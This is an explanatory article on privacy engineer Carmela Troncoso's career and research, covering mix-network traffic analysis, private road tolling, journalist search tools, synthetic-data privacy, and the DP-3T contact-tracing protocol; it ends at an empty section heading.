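# Carmela Troncoso: career, research and public positions in privacy engineering

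## How did Carmela Troncoso come to privacy engineering?

Carmela Troncoso is a Spanish telecommunication engineer and a scientific director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany. Her field is privacy engineering: building privacy protection into a system's design and checking that it holds. Most people outside that field who know her name know it from 2020, when she led the team behind DP-3T, a protocol with which phones warn their owners of contact with an infected person. Her career so far runs as follows:

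- 2006: degree in telecommunication engineering, University of Vigo, Spain
- by 2007 to 2011: doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, Belgium, then a postdoc there
- about 2011 to 2015: technical lead for security and privacy at Gradiant, a research and development centre in Galicia, Spain
- October 2015 to 2017: faculty member at the IMDEA Software Institute, Spain
- from November 2017: professor at EPFL in Lausanne, Switzerland, where she founded the SPRING group
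- since 1 March 2025: scientific director at the Max Planck institute

USENIX's short biography, *Carmela Troncoso, EPFL*, gives her degrees and the lengths of her two Spanish posts. Her Max Planck Society profile, *Professeur associé (EPF Lausanne) Carmela Troncoso, PhD*, gives the date of the directorship. USENIX lists four years at Gradiant without dates, so her start there in late 2011 is an estimate, counted back from October 2015. If the four years are exact, the postdoc lasted months at most.

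A privacy-enhancing technology (PET) is a technique, often cryptographic, that lets a system work while revealing less about people. Data minimisation means designing a system to collect and expose only the data its purpose needs. A designer can judge how well either protects people only after defining the adversary, meaning the party the system has to withstand, what that party can see and do, and what it already knows. For example, encrypted messaging stops a neighbour on the same Wi-Fi from reading a conversation, but it may not stop the company running the server from seeing who writes to whom and when.

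### The doctorate at Leuven

Troncoso went from Vigo to COSIC, the computer security and cryptography group at KU Leuven, where Bart Preneel and Claudia Diaz supervised her doctorate. Her later work included both attacking and building privacy systems, and two papers from 2007 already show both. *Two-sided Statistical Disclosure Attack* (Danezis, Diaz and Troncoso, 2007) describes a better way to uncover the recipients of anonymous messages when the network also carries anonymous replies. *Pripayd* (Troncoso, Danezis and colleagues, 2007) presents a car insurance scheme that charges by use without tracking the driver.

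In her thesis, *Design and Analysis Methods for Privacy Technologies* (2011), Troncoso complained that researchers were designing and testing privacy systems case by case, which made the systems hard to compare or to combine in a real product. She wanted general methods that would serve as the foundations of "a privacy engineering discipline". The first half of the thesis is about measuring how much a system leaks, and the second is about designing systems that leak little. It won the prize for best doctoral thesis in security and trust management from ERCIM, a European consortium of computer science and mathematics institutes.

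### Estimating who wrote to whom

The test case for the first half was the mix, a kind of relay that David Chaum proposed in 1981 for anonymous email. A mix collects a set number of messages, changes their appearance cryptographically, and sends them on in random order. Senders usually route a message through several mixes. An adversary who watches every wire cannot read the messages, but can still try to infer who communicates with whom from their timing and routes, which is called traffic analysis.

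Many earlier attacks returned only the most likely answer. Danezis and Troncoso, in *Vida* (2009), explained why that is not enough: "Bob is Alice's most likely correspondent" can be true at 99% certainty and also at 5%, and an analyst who acts on it needs to know which. Bayesian inference supplies the missing number. Troncoso and Danezis, in *The Bayesian Traffic Analysis of Mix Networks* (2009), first wrote down how the network behaves when people use it, then ran that description backwards from what the adversary saw. The unknown is the hidden state *HS*, meaning which input became which output inside every mix. With *O* for the observed traffic and *C* for the known rules of the system,

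Pr[*HS* | *O*, *C*] = Pr[all paths | *C*] / *Z*

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the basic model, the probability of all paths is the product of the probabilities of the single paths, up to a constant factor.

A small network shows how the rules work. Alice and Bob each send a message to mix 1, and Carol sends one to mix 2. Mix 1 passes one message to mix 2 and one to mix 3. Mix 2 delivers one message to Dora and passes the other to mix 3, which delivers its two messages to Emil and Frank. Each mix shuffled two messages, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hidden states. If all eight were equally likely, the probability of having written to Dora would be 1/2 for Carol and 1/4 each for Alice and Bob.

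But the adversary also knows how the software picks routes. Suppose it chooses one, two or three mixes with equal probability and never repeats a mix. Any particular one-mix path then has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and any particular path of two or three mixes has probability 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18. If Carol wrote to Dora, the three paths have lengths one, two and three, and the product of their probabilities is 1/9 × 1/18 × 1/18. If she did not, all three paths have length two, and the product is 1/18 × 1/18 × 1/18, half as much. Each case includes four hidden states. So without breaking any encryption, the adversary learns that the probability that Carol wrote to Dora is 2/3, and that it is only 1/6 each for Alice and Bob.

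Hundreds of messages produce too many hidden states to list, so Troncoso and Danezis sampled them. Their program starts from an arbitrary wiring of the mixes and proposes swapping two links inside one of them. In the basic version, it accepts the swap if the new wiring is at least as probable as the old one. Otherwise, it accepts the swap with a probability equal to the new wiring's probability divided by the old one's. The constant *Z* cancels out of that ratio, so the program doesn't have to compute it. The program records the current wiring every several thousand steps until it has 500 records. If Carol's message reaches Dora in 333 of them, the estimated probability that Dora received it is about 2/3.

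They then checked whether these estimates were accurate. Across 2,000 simulated observations, they compared the inferred probability of a randomly chosen link with how often links of that probability turned out to be real, and the two agreed about as closely as could be expected statistically. In a network of ten mixes, each waiting for twenty messages, no link had a probability above 0.4 after 100 messages had passed through, or above 0.1 after 1,000. They call this good anonymity. That seems right for 1,000 messages, but among 100 messages a 40% guess is forty times better than chance, which might not be safe enough for a whistle-blower.

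The result also covers only a single stretch of traffic, whereas people write to the same friends repeatedly. *Vida* addresses that case with a method that alternates between guessing who received each message and guessing each sender's habits, using each guess to improve the other. The 2009 model did not cover fast networks such as Tor, where an adversary sees only part of the traffic but gets precise timings.

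### A road toll without a map of the driver's life

For the design half, Troncoso worked on systems that charge drivers by use. Commercial schemes of the time sent detailed location data to the company. In *PriPAYD*, the insurance design, a box in the car calculates the premium and sends the insurer only aggregated data. This protects the driver's privacy, but the insurer has to trust a figure calculated in the driver's car.

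Road tolls raise the same difficulty, and *PrETP* (2010) solved it with cryptography. Troncoso wrote the paper with Josep Balasch, Alfredo Rial, Preneel, Ingrid Verbauwhede and the legal researcher Christophe Geuens. Its main tool is the commitment, a digital sealed envelope that hides a value and prevents whoever sealed it from later claiming that it held a different one. A commitment to a price *p* is the number g₀^p × g₁^r (mod *n*), where g₀, g₁ and *n* are public and *r* is a random number that hides the price. For example, a trip might have three segments priced 2, 3 and 1.

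1. The box in the car matches its GPS positions to a stored map and price list, and computes the fee: 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.
2. For each segment it produces a scrambled fingerprint of the place and time, a commitment to the price, and a proof that the price is one the provider has signed. The proof does not reveal which one.
3. At the end of the tax period it signs and sends the fee of 6, the sum of the three random numbers, and the three sealed packages. No location leaves the car.
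4. The provider multiplies the three commitments. Multiplication adds the exponents, so the product must equal a commitment to 2 + 3 + 1. A driver who reports a fee of 5 fails here.
5. Now and then a roadside camera photographs the car, say on the second segment. The provider sends the car this evidence, and the box opens that one package, showing the place, the time and the price of 3. The other two stay sealed.

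If a driver seals a price of 1 for the second segment and reports a total of 4, the sum check passes, but the photograph exposes the wrong price. If the driver switches the box off for that segment, there is no package to match the photograph. The signed price list in step 2 stops a driver from adding a single package priced at −5 to cut the bill from 6 to 1. Without the list, this cleverer fraud could work because the cameras would almost never check that one package. At one package per kilometre, an average month of driving produces about 1,500.

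Balasch and colleagues built the box from off-the-shelf parts for about $500 and drove it 24 kilometres around a city in an hour. With their strongest keys, the box needed about 33 minutes of computing for the trip and could keep up with an average speed of only 57 km/h, so a motorway version would have needed a faster chip or weaker keys. With the shortest keys, the monthly data was less than 2 megabytes, about the same as for sending the raw GPS trace.

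The provider still knows who the customer is, the total fee and the number of segments. If the only prices are 1, 2 and 3, then three segments costing 6 in total leave 7 of the 27 possible price sequences, and on a real map that could narrow down the route. Balasch and colleagues suggest padding the bill with dummy segments priced at zero, which requires more computing and data. The scheme also assumes that the road authority does not fake its photographs, and it does not protect drivers on roads where cameras capture every car.

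### What "minimise data" means to an engineer

"Privacy by design" was already a regulators' slogan in 2011, and it later entered European law through Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation. That year, Troncoso, Diaz and Seda Gürses examined what engineers should do with it in their paper "Engineering Privacy by Design". In a November talk, recorded as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), Diaz presented their argument that the principles are too vague to build from and that data minimisation is the necessary first step.

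The paper's two cases were road tolls and anonymous electronic petitions. A toll provider must know who the driver is but not where the car went, while a petition site must know what people support but not who they are. No fixed list of forbidden data would therefore work, and the abstract of *Engineering Privacy by Design* on the Oxford Internet Institute's seminar page warns against "privacy by design" checklists that a company can complete without reducing the risks.

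Troncoso (2017), in the lecture slides *privacy-preserving systems*, sets out an order of work for engineers, using a road toll as the example. The engineer first defines the function, which is to charge people for driving, and then separates the components the user controls from those the provider controls. Next, the engineer lists the data each task needs and works out which of it has to pass between the two sides. Location is needed only to compute the bill, so the user's components can send the amount due and keep the location. The provider then can't check the bill, so the engineer adds only what is needed to restore that ability. Companies usually work in the opposite direction, starting out wanting all the data and cutting back until their lawyers are satisfied.

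The same slides call data minimisation "a bad metaphor", although Troncoso had put it at the centre of her method. The criticism is fair, because the toll box records every position of the car and adds commitments and proofs, so the system as a whole holds more data than before and only the provider holds less. "Engineering Privacy by Design Reloaded", which the same three authors presented in Amsterdam in 2015, restated the goal as minimising privacy risks and the trust that users must place in others. It broke this goal down into six things to minimise: collection, disclosure, centralisation, replication, retention, and linkability, meaning how easily someone can connect two records to the same person.

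What users have to trust depends on where their data ends up. If it stays on the user's device, the provider cannot leak, sell or repurpose it. If it is stored on a server under a key that only the user holds, the user relies on the encryption instead of the server operator's good behaviour. If it is split across several servers, the user has to trust only that they will not collude. Every version still requires some trust. According to passages from the thesis in a set of reading notes, HackMD's *Design and analysis methods for privacy technologies*, the provider supplies the toll box and drivers can hardly check its insides. Troncoso addressed this by letting drivers see everything the box sends out.

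### Gradiant and IMDEA

At Gradiant, Troncoso worked with companies to bring secure and privacy-friendly products to market, according to USENIX. It is harder to establish which products these were. Her name does appear on PRIPARE, an EU-funded project to prepare industry for privacy by design, whose partners included the IT company Atos, Inria and KU Leuven. She spoke on privacy-enhancing technologies at the project's workshop in Ulm in March 2015 (Troncoso, 2015, *Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, slides). That August, she and six co-authors proposed a common privacy engineering framework in *Contribution to Study Period on Privacy Engineering Framework* (Kung, Jouvray et al., 2015).

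In PRIPARE, Troncoso explained PETs to practitioners and helped draft guidance for them, which is different work from proving a protocol secure. These years may also have prompted the shift from data to risk and trust, since "Reloaded" dates from 2015 too, but there is little evidence for this beyond the timing.

In October 2015 she returned to full-time research at IMDEA. In the second part of her 2017 slides, which date from this period, she extends the Leuven analysis well beyond email. She analyses anonymity in terms of the probability that a given person performed a given action, based on what the adversary observed, and treats other privacy goals the same way. Troncoso used this approach to argue that deleting names does not make a dataset safe, citing research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of those in the phone records of 1.5 million people. She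 concluded that anonymising data is a weak protection that should be used only alongside contractual and organisational ones.

The design work won a European prize for privacy research just after she had left for EPFL. The French data protection authority, CNIL, and the computer science institute Inria run the prize, and the CNIL call for entries listed privacy by design among its topics. The 2017 prize went to Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz for "Reloaded", according to ETH WPF's *Prof Carmela Troncoso wins award on data privacy engineering*. They received it on 26 January 2018, according to McLoon, Paez and colleagues (2018) in *CNIL And INRIA Award Privacy Protection Price To European Research Team*.

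## What did the lab she founded at EPFL build and find?

The ETH Board, which governs Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, appointed Troncoso as a tenure-track assistant professor in September 2017, according to EPFL's *Dr Carmela Troncoso named Tenure Track Assistant Professor* (2017). She started that November and founded SPRING, the Security and Privacy Engineering group. The group builds and checks privacy protections, and EPFL (2022) describes its research as support for software engineers.

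The Board promoted her to associate professor in 2023. EPFL (2023) mentioned her international reputation in security and data protection, her teaching and her commitment outside the university. Her EPFL profile page, *Carmela Troncoso*, lists eight past doctoral students: Sandra Siby (2022), Sylvain Chatel, Kasra EdalatNejad, Bogdan Kulynych, Christian Mouchet and Sinem Sav (all 2023), Theresa Stadler (2024) and Klim Kireev (2025). EdalatNejad, Stadler and Kulynych are first authors on the three projects described below.

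The same profile lists a 2019 Google Security and Privacy Research Award, but not Google's reasons for giving it. Troncoso also won the 2022 EPFL Latsis University Prize, which is worth 25,000 Swiss francs and honours researchers under 40. EPFL's announcement credits her with work towards a digital society that preserves privacy. It cites tools SPRING built for journalists, for Covid-19 exposure warnings and for aid organisations that use biometrics. It also cites SPRING's findings that encrypted DNS, which hides the website names a browser looks up, falls far short of protecting users, and that synthetic data carries privacy risks.

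### A search engine for investigative journalists

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) is the network behind the Panama Papers, an investigation of offshore accounts. Its members hold documents that could help colleagues on other continents. But advertising a leak puts the source at risk, and asking around about a company may give away the story. ICIJ asked SPRING whether the consortium's members could search each other's files while keeping those risks low. *DatashareNetwork* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2020) presents a design for such a search system, by four members of SPRING, three ICIJ staff and an independent co-author.

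They ruled out a central database because it would attract hackers and subpoenas. ICIJ also did not want its members to have to trust it with their privacy. They based much of the rest of the design on a survey of 70 members. Only 38% had a computer permanently online, so the searcher and the owner of a document would often not be online at the same time, but 77% were willing to wait hours or days for an answer. Because 60% wanted a conversation before deciding to share anything, the system helps members find documents but does not deliver them.

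Suppose Alice is investigating a company, and Bob, whom she has never met, has documents about it.

1. Each month ICIJ issues every member a limited number of single-use tokens. It signs them blind, meaning that it can later recognise a valid token but cannot tell whose it was.
2. Bob's software extracts the names of people, companies and places from each document. It scrambles every name with a secret number that stays on his computer, mixes in the number of the document, and posts the resulting tags on a shared bulletin board under a pseudonym.
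3. Alice's software scrambles her search terms with a fresh secret number of her own, pads the list to ten terms, and posts it with one token. She connects through Tor, which hides her network address.
4. Bob's software checks the token and scrambles Alice's terms a second time, with his secret. It cannot read them. It leaves the result in a mailbox whose address only his software and hers can compute.
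5. Alice's software removes her own scrambling. That leaves her terms scrambled with Bob's secret alone, which it can compare with his tags, document by document. A document that contains all her terms is a match.
6. Alice writes to Bob's pseudonym through the mailboxes. If they agree to share, they move to another secure channel.

Step 5 works because scrambling a name means raising a number to a power, and the order of the powers does not matter. In a small example, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the company's name corresponds to 3 and Bob's secret is 5. He scrambles the name by computing 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13. Alice's secret is 6, so she computes 3⁶ = 729 and posts the remainder, 16. Bob raises 16 to the fifth power and sends back the remainder, 6. With these numbers, Alice can undo her sixth power by squaring, and 6² = 36 leaves 13, which is Bob's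 number for the company. Bob saw only 16, which Alice could have produced from another name with a different secret. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work back to the secrets.

Traffic analysis could still reveal that Alice and Bob are talking. So each journalist's software sends dummy messages to every colleague at random times, and replaces a dummy with a real message when there is one to send. With 1,000 journalists and four messages a day to each colleague, this uses 16.5 megabytes per person per day, and a real message waits six hours on average. Checking the search replies from 999 colleagues with 1,000 documents each takes about 27 seconds.

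The design is weaker against an adversary who has bribed or hacked a member. A searcher learns which of her terms each document contains, even when no document contains them all. An intruder who tests ten names at a time could therefore check 1,000 names against Bob's whole collection in 100 queries. EdalatNejad and colleagues say the design protects documents about as well as an ideal system that reveals only how many documents match. That seems generous, since by their own formulas the same attack on the ideal system could take on the order of a million queries for a collection of 1,000 documents. Because every owner answers every query, the same 100 queries would also cover the rest of the network. The protection therefore depends heavily on how many tokens ICIJ hands out. EdalatNejad returned to the problem in his thesis, *Bridging the gap between theoretical and practical privacy technologies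 for at-risk populations* (published under his full surname, Edalatnejadkhamene, 2023), where he designed searches that can reveal as little as a single bit, such as whether a collection contains any match.

### Which tool do the journalists use?

Datashare and DatashareNetwork are easy to confuse. Datashare is ICIJ's own software, which reporters use to search and organise large collections of documents. DatashareNetwork is the planned addition for searching colleagues' collections. The 2020 paper shortens "DatashareNetwork" to "Datashare", and C4DT (2022), EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, described the collaboration as being on "Datashare".

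Datashare is the one with a record of use. Reporters used it for the Luanda Leaks, according to ICIJ's *‘Trust and technology’ at heart of latest collaborative journalism tool* (2020). In *‘We wouldn’t have been able to do Pandora Papers without it’*, ICIJ staff call the software essential to the 2021 Pandora Papers investigation and count more than 20,000 downloads over four years.

DatashareNetwork has moved more slowly. In 2020 SPRING had prototyped the search and the tokens but had not built the messaging, and ICIJ expected a trial in 2021. Thinkst's *DatashareNetwork* (2023), a conference talk abstract, describes the move from academic prototype to deployment at ICIJ. In the talk's slides, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues report a study with more than 30 journalists, who preferred the private search to a conventional one that could do more. They also describe a deployment planned to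 start with tens of journalists and grow to about 300.

There is little evidence beyond that. Wouter Lueks's undated staff page at CISPA, a German security research centre, describes deployment as under way. *Datashare Network Server*, the PyPI download page, describes the server software as a work in progress. C4DT's *DatashareNetwork* page, last edited in March 2023, lists C4DT's own support for the project as inactive. There is no clear public evidence that any investigation has relied on DatashareNetwork.

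### Does synthetic data protect the people behind it?

Synthetic data consists of artificial records generated by a model trained on real ones. Its promoters say it can be used to share hospital data, for example, without exposing patients, because no artificial record belongs to a real person. Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu (University College London) and Troncoso tested this claim in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2020) and compared synthetic data with older ways of anonymising. The peer-reviewed version appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

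Their adversary knows one person's record and wants to find out whether it was in the original data. Membership alone can be damaging, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. The adversary sees only the published synthetic data, but knows which program generated it and has a separate sample of similar people. The adversary first runs that program on several groups drawn from the sample, then on the same groups with the target's record added. The adversary then trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of output using simple features, such as averages, frequency counts and correlations, and applies it to the published data.

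Stadler and colleagues scored the protection as a "privacy gain". If *p* is the probability that the adversary guesses correctly, starting from even odds, then

privacy gain = 1 − (2*p* − 1)

A gain of 1 means the adversary does no better than a coin toss, and a gain of 0 means the adversary always guesses right, as with the raw data. At a gain of 0.8, the adversary guesses right 60% of the time.

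They ran the attack on Texas hospital records and on Adult, a standard benchmark dataset, drawing 1,000 records at a time. From each dataset they picked five people at random and five with unusual records, such as very high hospital charges. For the random people, the gain was close to 1. For four of the five unusual Texas patients, it averaged less than 0.8 with all three ordinary generators, even when the attack used only simple summary statistics. For one of these patients, the gain was below 0.005 with a generator called CTGAN, so the adversary was right more than 99% of the time.

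This is because an ordinary patient among 1,000 barely changes any average or count, while a patient with an enormous bill raises the average and widens the range. A generator that reproduces those features also reproduces that patient's effect on them. It is also hard to predict who is exposed. On the Adult data, the lowest gain from the simplest generator fell from 0.64 to below 0.32 when the adversary looked at correlations instead of summary statistics, and a different person became the most vulnerable.

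Differential privacy is meant to solve this by guaranteeing mathematically that adding or removing one person changes the output by no more than a set amount. Stadler and colleagues tested two generators designed to provide this guarantee, at a setting that should have kept the gain above 0.89, but two of the five unusual Texas patients got less than 0.1. The error was in the software, which read the range of values and the list of categories from the private data, outside the part that the guarantee covered. After they fixed this, most of the unusual records had the promised protection.

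The protection made the data less useful. A model trained on 1,000 real records predicted a patient's risk of death, on a five-level scale, with 72.2% accuracy. Training on data anonymised with an NHS England procedure, which removes rare records and caps extreme values, gave 70.5%. Ordinary synthetic data gave 68.0%, and a differentially private version with a fairly weak guarantee gave 62.0%. Some simple statistics were also far off. The average accommodation charge was about $10,000 in the real data and more than $218,000 in one synthetic version. Giving the generator the exact range of the real values removed most of that error, but it also left three of the five unusual patients with a privacy gain of 0.35 or less.

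Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation, especially for studying rare cases such as fraud. Their results are slightly more favourable to synthetic data than this suggests. The NHS procedure left three of the five unusual patients with a gain of 0.3 or less against at least one attack, and synthetic data protected those three better. It also hid how long patients had stayed in hospital much better. The loss of accuracy might be worth it for someone who needs only rough patterns from a large dataset.

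The 2020 study's figures come from five generators and a few hand-picked people, and newer generators could do better or worse. *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (2024) returned to the comparison. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) addresses how to measure the risk, and *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) examines attacks centred on the generating model, which the 2020 study did not cover. All three cite that study, but citing it does not confirm its exact numbers, which come from one experiment. The conflict between privacy and utility will probably outlast those numbers, because data that preserves a rare case well enough to study it also preserves evidence that the case was in the original data.

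### Pushing back from outside the system

ICIJ was a willing partner for DatashareNetwork, but many people have to live with systems whose owners don't want to change them. For such cases, Kulynych, Rebekah Overdorf, Troncoso and Seda Gürses (2018) proposed "protective optimization technologies" in *POTs*. These tools would let the people affected by an optimising system change its inputs so that it does them less harm.

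Their main example is Leonia, a small New Jersey town beside a highway that leads to a bridge into New York City. When the highway was busy, the navigation app Waze sent drivers through the town. Leonia closed its streets to outside traffic, but that turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues instead calculated which streets the town should slow down, with speed bumps or lower limits for example, so that no route through town would be faster than the highway. Their program looks for the solution that changes the shortest total length of road.

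Suppose the highway takes 5 minutes and two routes through town take 4 and 4½ minutes, both using a main street that takes 2 minutes. If the town slows that street so it takes 3 minutes, neither route is faster than the highway, so Waze would not divert drivers onto them. On a map of Leonia, the model predicted that Waze would divert drivers through town once highway traffic slowed to about 31 mph. If the town could make any street up to 75% slower, it could keep them out until the highway slowed to 19 mph. But residents' own trips would take longer, and speed bumps would not help once highway traffic stopped.

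The case for POTs is partly that Leonia's residents know better than Waze how the traffic affects them, and partly that they can act even if Waze has no incentive to help. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness usually assume that the provider will install the fix. They also tend to study whether a system treats its users equally, which leaves out people like Leonia's residents, who may not use the app at all. If a provider works to defeat a POT, its effort shows how much it wants to keep control.

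A provider could object that this is just gaming the system. Kulynych and colleagues accept that POTs can subvert or even sabotage a system, but defend them as a resource for the people least equipped to deal with its effects. That defence is reasonable for Leonia, which had already tried a more direct remedy. It is weaker for POTs in general, because people without a just complaint can use them too.

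Kulynych and colleagues also acknowledge that their plan probably moves traffic to other places, and they consider it legitimate to shift harm to where it does less damage. But Leonia's planners have little reason to find out whether the next town can cope better with the traffic, and that town has no say in the decision.

Their second case, a simulated bank, has the same problem. Volunteers take out and repay carefully chosen loans to train the bank's model to stop wrongly rejecting people with little money in their accounts. Ten such loans, added to 800 past ones, prevented nine wrongful rejections but also led the model to approve more people who would not repay. Kulynych and colleagues note that the volunteers could tune the method to limit such side effects, but doubt whether easier credit helps poor borrowers in the long run, since it may draw them into expensive debt.

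If several groups deploy POTs against the same system, the group with the most money and expertise will probably win. Kulynych and colleagues answer that designers must build POTs that let weaker groups respond, but they do not explain how to keep stronger groups from using the same tools. A wealthy suburb could hire engineers to run the Leonia calculation and push its traffic into a poorer town that cannot afford to respond.

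## What was her part in the DP-3T contact-tracing protocol, and how did it fare?

In March 2020, health workers in many countries could no longer keep up with contact tracing, which means finding and warning everyone an infected person may have infected. They interviewed patients one at a time, and patients could not name strangers they had been near, such as other passengers on a bus. People also passed on about half of all infections before they had symptoms, so warnings had to be fast. Several research groups proposed that phones record which other phones came near them and later warn owners who might have been infected.

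A record of who met whom is also useful for surveillance. According to Alpañés (2022), in *Carmela Troncoso, la guardiana informática de la privacidad*, Troncoso had not planned to write an app. But after talking to epidemiologists, she concluded that somebody would build one with or without her, so she tried to design one that respected its users as much as possible.

She led the team behind DP-3T (Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing) and is the first author of its white paper. The version of 25 May 2020, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, lists 34 people under 11 institutional headings in nine countries. They include her former supervisor Preneel, her long-standing co-author Gürses, Lueks and Stadler from SPRING, and the EPFL epidemiologist Marcel Salathé. RegHorizon's *Prof. Dr. Carmela Troncoso* instead describes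 a team of 30 from 13 countries, which may refer to nationalities.

### How the protocol works

The white paper describes three versions. The simplest works like this:

1. Each day the phone computes a new secret key from the previous day's key: SK_t = H(SK_{t−1}). *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do forwards and infeasible to reverse.
2. From the day's key the phone derives its ephemeral identifiers, random-looking codes of 16 bytes each: EphID_1 || … || EphID_n = PRG(PRF(SK_t, "broadcast key")). The inner function turns the key and a fixed public phrase into a new secret number. The outer one stretches that number into a long string, which the phone cuts into *n* codes. If each code lasts 15 minutes, *n* is 24 × 60 / 15 = 96. The phone broadcasts the codes over Bluetooth in random order.
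3. Phones nearby store each code they receive, with the signal strength and the date, and delete it after 14 days.
4. A user who tests positive gets permission from the health authority to upload the key for the first day on which they were contagious. Their phone then starts again with a fresh random key.
5. Every phone regularly downloads the new keys, recreates the codes and looks for them in its own memory.

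Suppose Bob sits next to Alice, a stranger, on a train from 10:00 to 10:40 on Monday, and her phone changes its code every 15 minutes. Bob's phone stores three of her 96 codes for that day. Alice falls ill on Wednesday and tests positive on Thursday. The health authority judges that she was contagious from Monday, so she uploads Monday's key. Bob's phone uses that key to derive the keys for the next three days, and generates 4 × 96 = 384 codes. Three of them match the codes it stored. The phone uses the signal strength to estimate his exposure, and warns him if the total for the day exceeds the health authority's threshold.

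The server's operator gets Alice's key, a random number, and learns nothing about Bob or the train. The operator can also see the internet address she uploaded from, which might identify her, so Troncoso and colleagues advised operators not to record it. The app shows Bob that he was exposed but not who exposed him, though he could guess if he had met only one person.

An eavesdropper who records Bluetooth signals at the station gets a meaningless code that soon changes. But once Alice has uploaded her key, the eavesdropper can recreate all her codes since Monday and look for them in old recordings. An eavesdropper with receivers at the station and at her gym could then tell that the same infected person had visited both. Her internet provider could infer a positive test from the upload itself, so all phones send dummy uploads from time to time.

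The second version prevents most of this tracking by using an unrelated random number for every code. Instead of a list of keys, the server publishes a compressed filter that phones can check their stored codes against. Patients can also leave out periods they want to keep private, such as Friday night. But at Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day, each phone would have had to download about 17 megabytes a day, compared with 0.19 for the simple version. The third version is a compromise that uses a new key every few hours.

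### The split with PEPP-PT

DP-3T began inside a larger project, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT). PEPP-PT involved 130 organisations from eight countries, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss pull out of European contact tracing App project*. The project said it had signed up seven governments, Fortune (2020) reported. Its members disagreed about what the server should do.

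In the centralised designs, the server creates every phone's codes and keeps a permanent pseudonym for each user. When Alice tests positive, her phone uploads the codes it has received, including Bob's. The server matches them to Bob's pseudonym and works out whether he is at risk. After enough uploads, the server's operator could map who had met whom, including people who never caught the virus.

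Salathé left on 17 April, saying PEPP-PT was not open enough. CISPA left a day later and, in *Contact Tracing App for the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* (2020), cited the project's direction, lack of transparency and unclear governance. Troncoso was one of about 300 researchers who signed a joint statement dated 19 April, which CISPA also published. The signatories wanted governments to reject any system that allowed someone to reconstruct people's contacts. They also demanded that apps be voluntary and open to inspection, and that governments be able to switch them off after the crisis. Their fear of misuse was realistic, since Singapore later gave its police access to data from its own centralised system.

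Supporters of centralised systems also had serious arguments. Britain and France argued that people should trust their health authorities with the data. The French research institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, which designed the centralised protocol ROBERT, argued that decentralised systems were hard to defend against malicious users. Inria also thought that sending out information about infected people had more drawbacks than leaving it with health authorities, according to The Register (2020). With DP-3T, a malicious user could modify the app to record exactly when it received each code and learn, for example, that the infected person was on the 10:00 train. To learn this in a centralised system, the user would need many accounts, each used for a short time.

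France's Académie des sciences (2020) noted in a footnote that access to ROBERT's server reveals part of infected people's social network, while DP-3T makes it easier for outsiders to find out who is infected. The choice therefore depends partly on whether one is more afraid of the state or of the neighbours. A server can expose a whole country at once, while a neighbour can expose only a few people. That is a good reason to prefer DP-3T, though someone in a small village might reasonably prefer ROBERT.

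The argument about malicious users is weaker. Troncoso and colleagues pointed out that in ROBERT an infected person could trigger a false alarm after being diagnosed, by adding a victim's code to the upload. In DP-3T an attacker has to broadcast signals before the diagnosis.

Apple did much to decide the dispute. iPhones did not let centralised apps monitor other devices over Bluetooth in the background, so users would have had to keep the app open with the phone unlocked, according to Reuters' *European coalition takes shape on coronavirus contact tracing* (2020). On 26 April Germany, until then PEPP-PT's most important backer, switched to the decentralised approach, the broadcaster DW reported. Vincent Roca, an Inria researcher, was still unhappy a year later, and asked in his slides what would have happened if people had stated the trade-off clearly in April 2020 (Roca, 2021).

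### Depending on Apple and Google

Apple and Google announced their own system, Exposure Notification, in April 2020. It closely resembles DP-3T, but the phone picks a new random key every day instead of deriving it from the last one. Troncoso and colleagues described it as a special case of the third version of DP-3T, with one key for the whole day, and recommended changing keys every two or four hours. Switzerland released a pilot of its app, SwissCovid, on 25 May, and launched it nationally that summer. The pilot was the first official release to use Exposure Notification, according to *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020). More than 40 apps eventually used the system.

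The designers needed Apple and Google because only they could make the app run in the background, limit its battery use, and connect iPhones with Android phones. That gave the companies control over public health decisions. For example, the Swiss epidemiologists wanted to add up each person's exposure over a day, but the first version of the companies' system did not support this. The Swiss, Spanish, Portuguese and Estonian apps had to query the system repeatedly, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours. Owners of older iPhones, such as the iPhone 6, had to wait six months to use the apps.

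In a January 2021 talk, *Privacy by Design from Theory to Practice in the Context of COVID-19*, Troncoso described her team's protocol as the theory. Her slide on the practice reads "Google and Apple decide". She gave the example of a rule that phones could release a key only after it had expired, so an infected user had to upload the last key a day later, and the developers had to redesign the permission step and the dummy uploads. Troncoso thought the rule unnecessary. She asked whether future systems could do without the two companies, or at least whether outsiders could verify that the keys were really random.

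Her team had designed a permission code tied cryptographically to the keys a patient uploads, so that the patient could not easily pass it on. Most health services were not computerised enough for this and gave patients simple codes by phone, post or text message. Only Belgium adopted a light version of the original design. Ordinary firewalls and traffic-management software also recorded more about users than expected, and the team revised its rules for server logs several times.

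Troncoso compares digital infrastructure to a road, which is hard to remove once built, and nobody knows who will use it or why. She repeated in a second talk, *Designing technology in pandemic times* (2021), that infrastructure is hard to remove, and added that it is hard to control. DP-3T was designed to address this by ending by itself when people stopped using it and the data expired. That works for the app and the server. By Troncoso's own standard, the project's most uncomfortable result is probably that it works less well for the part inside the phones' operating systems, which only Apple and Google can remove.

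### Attacks on DP-3T and SwissCovid

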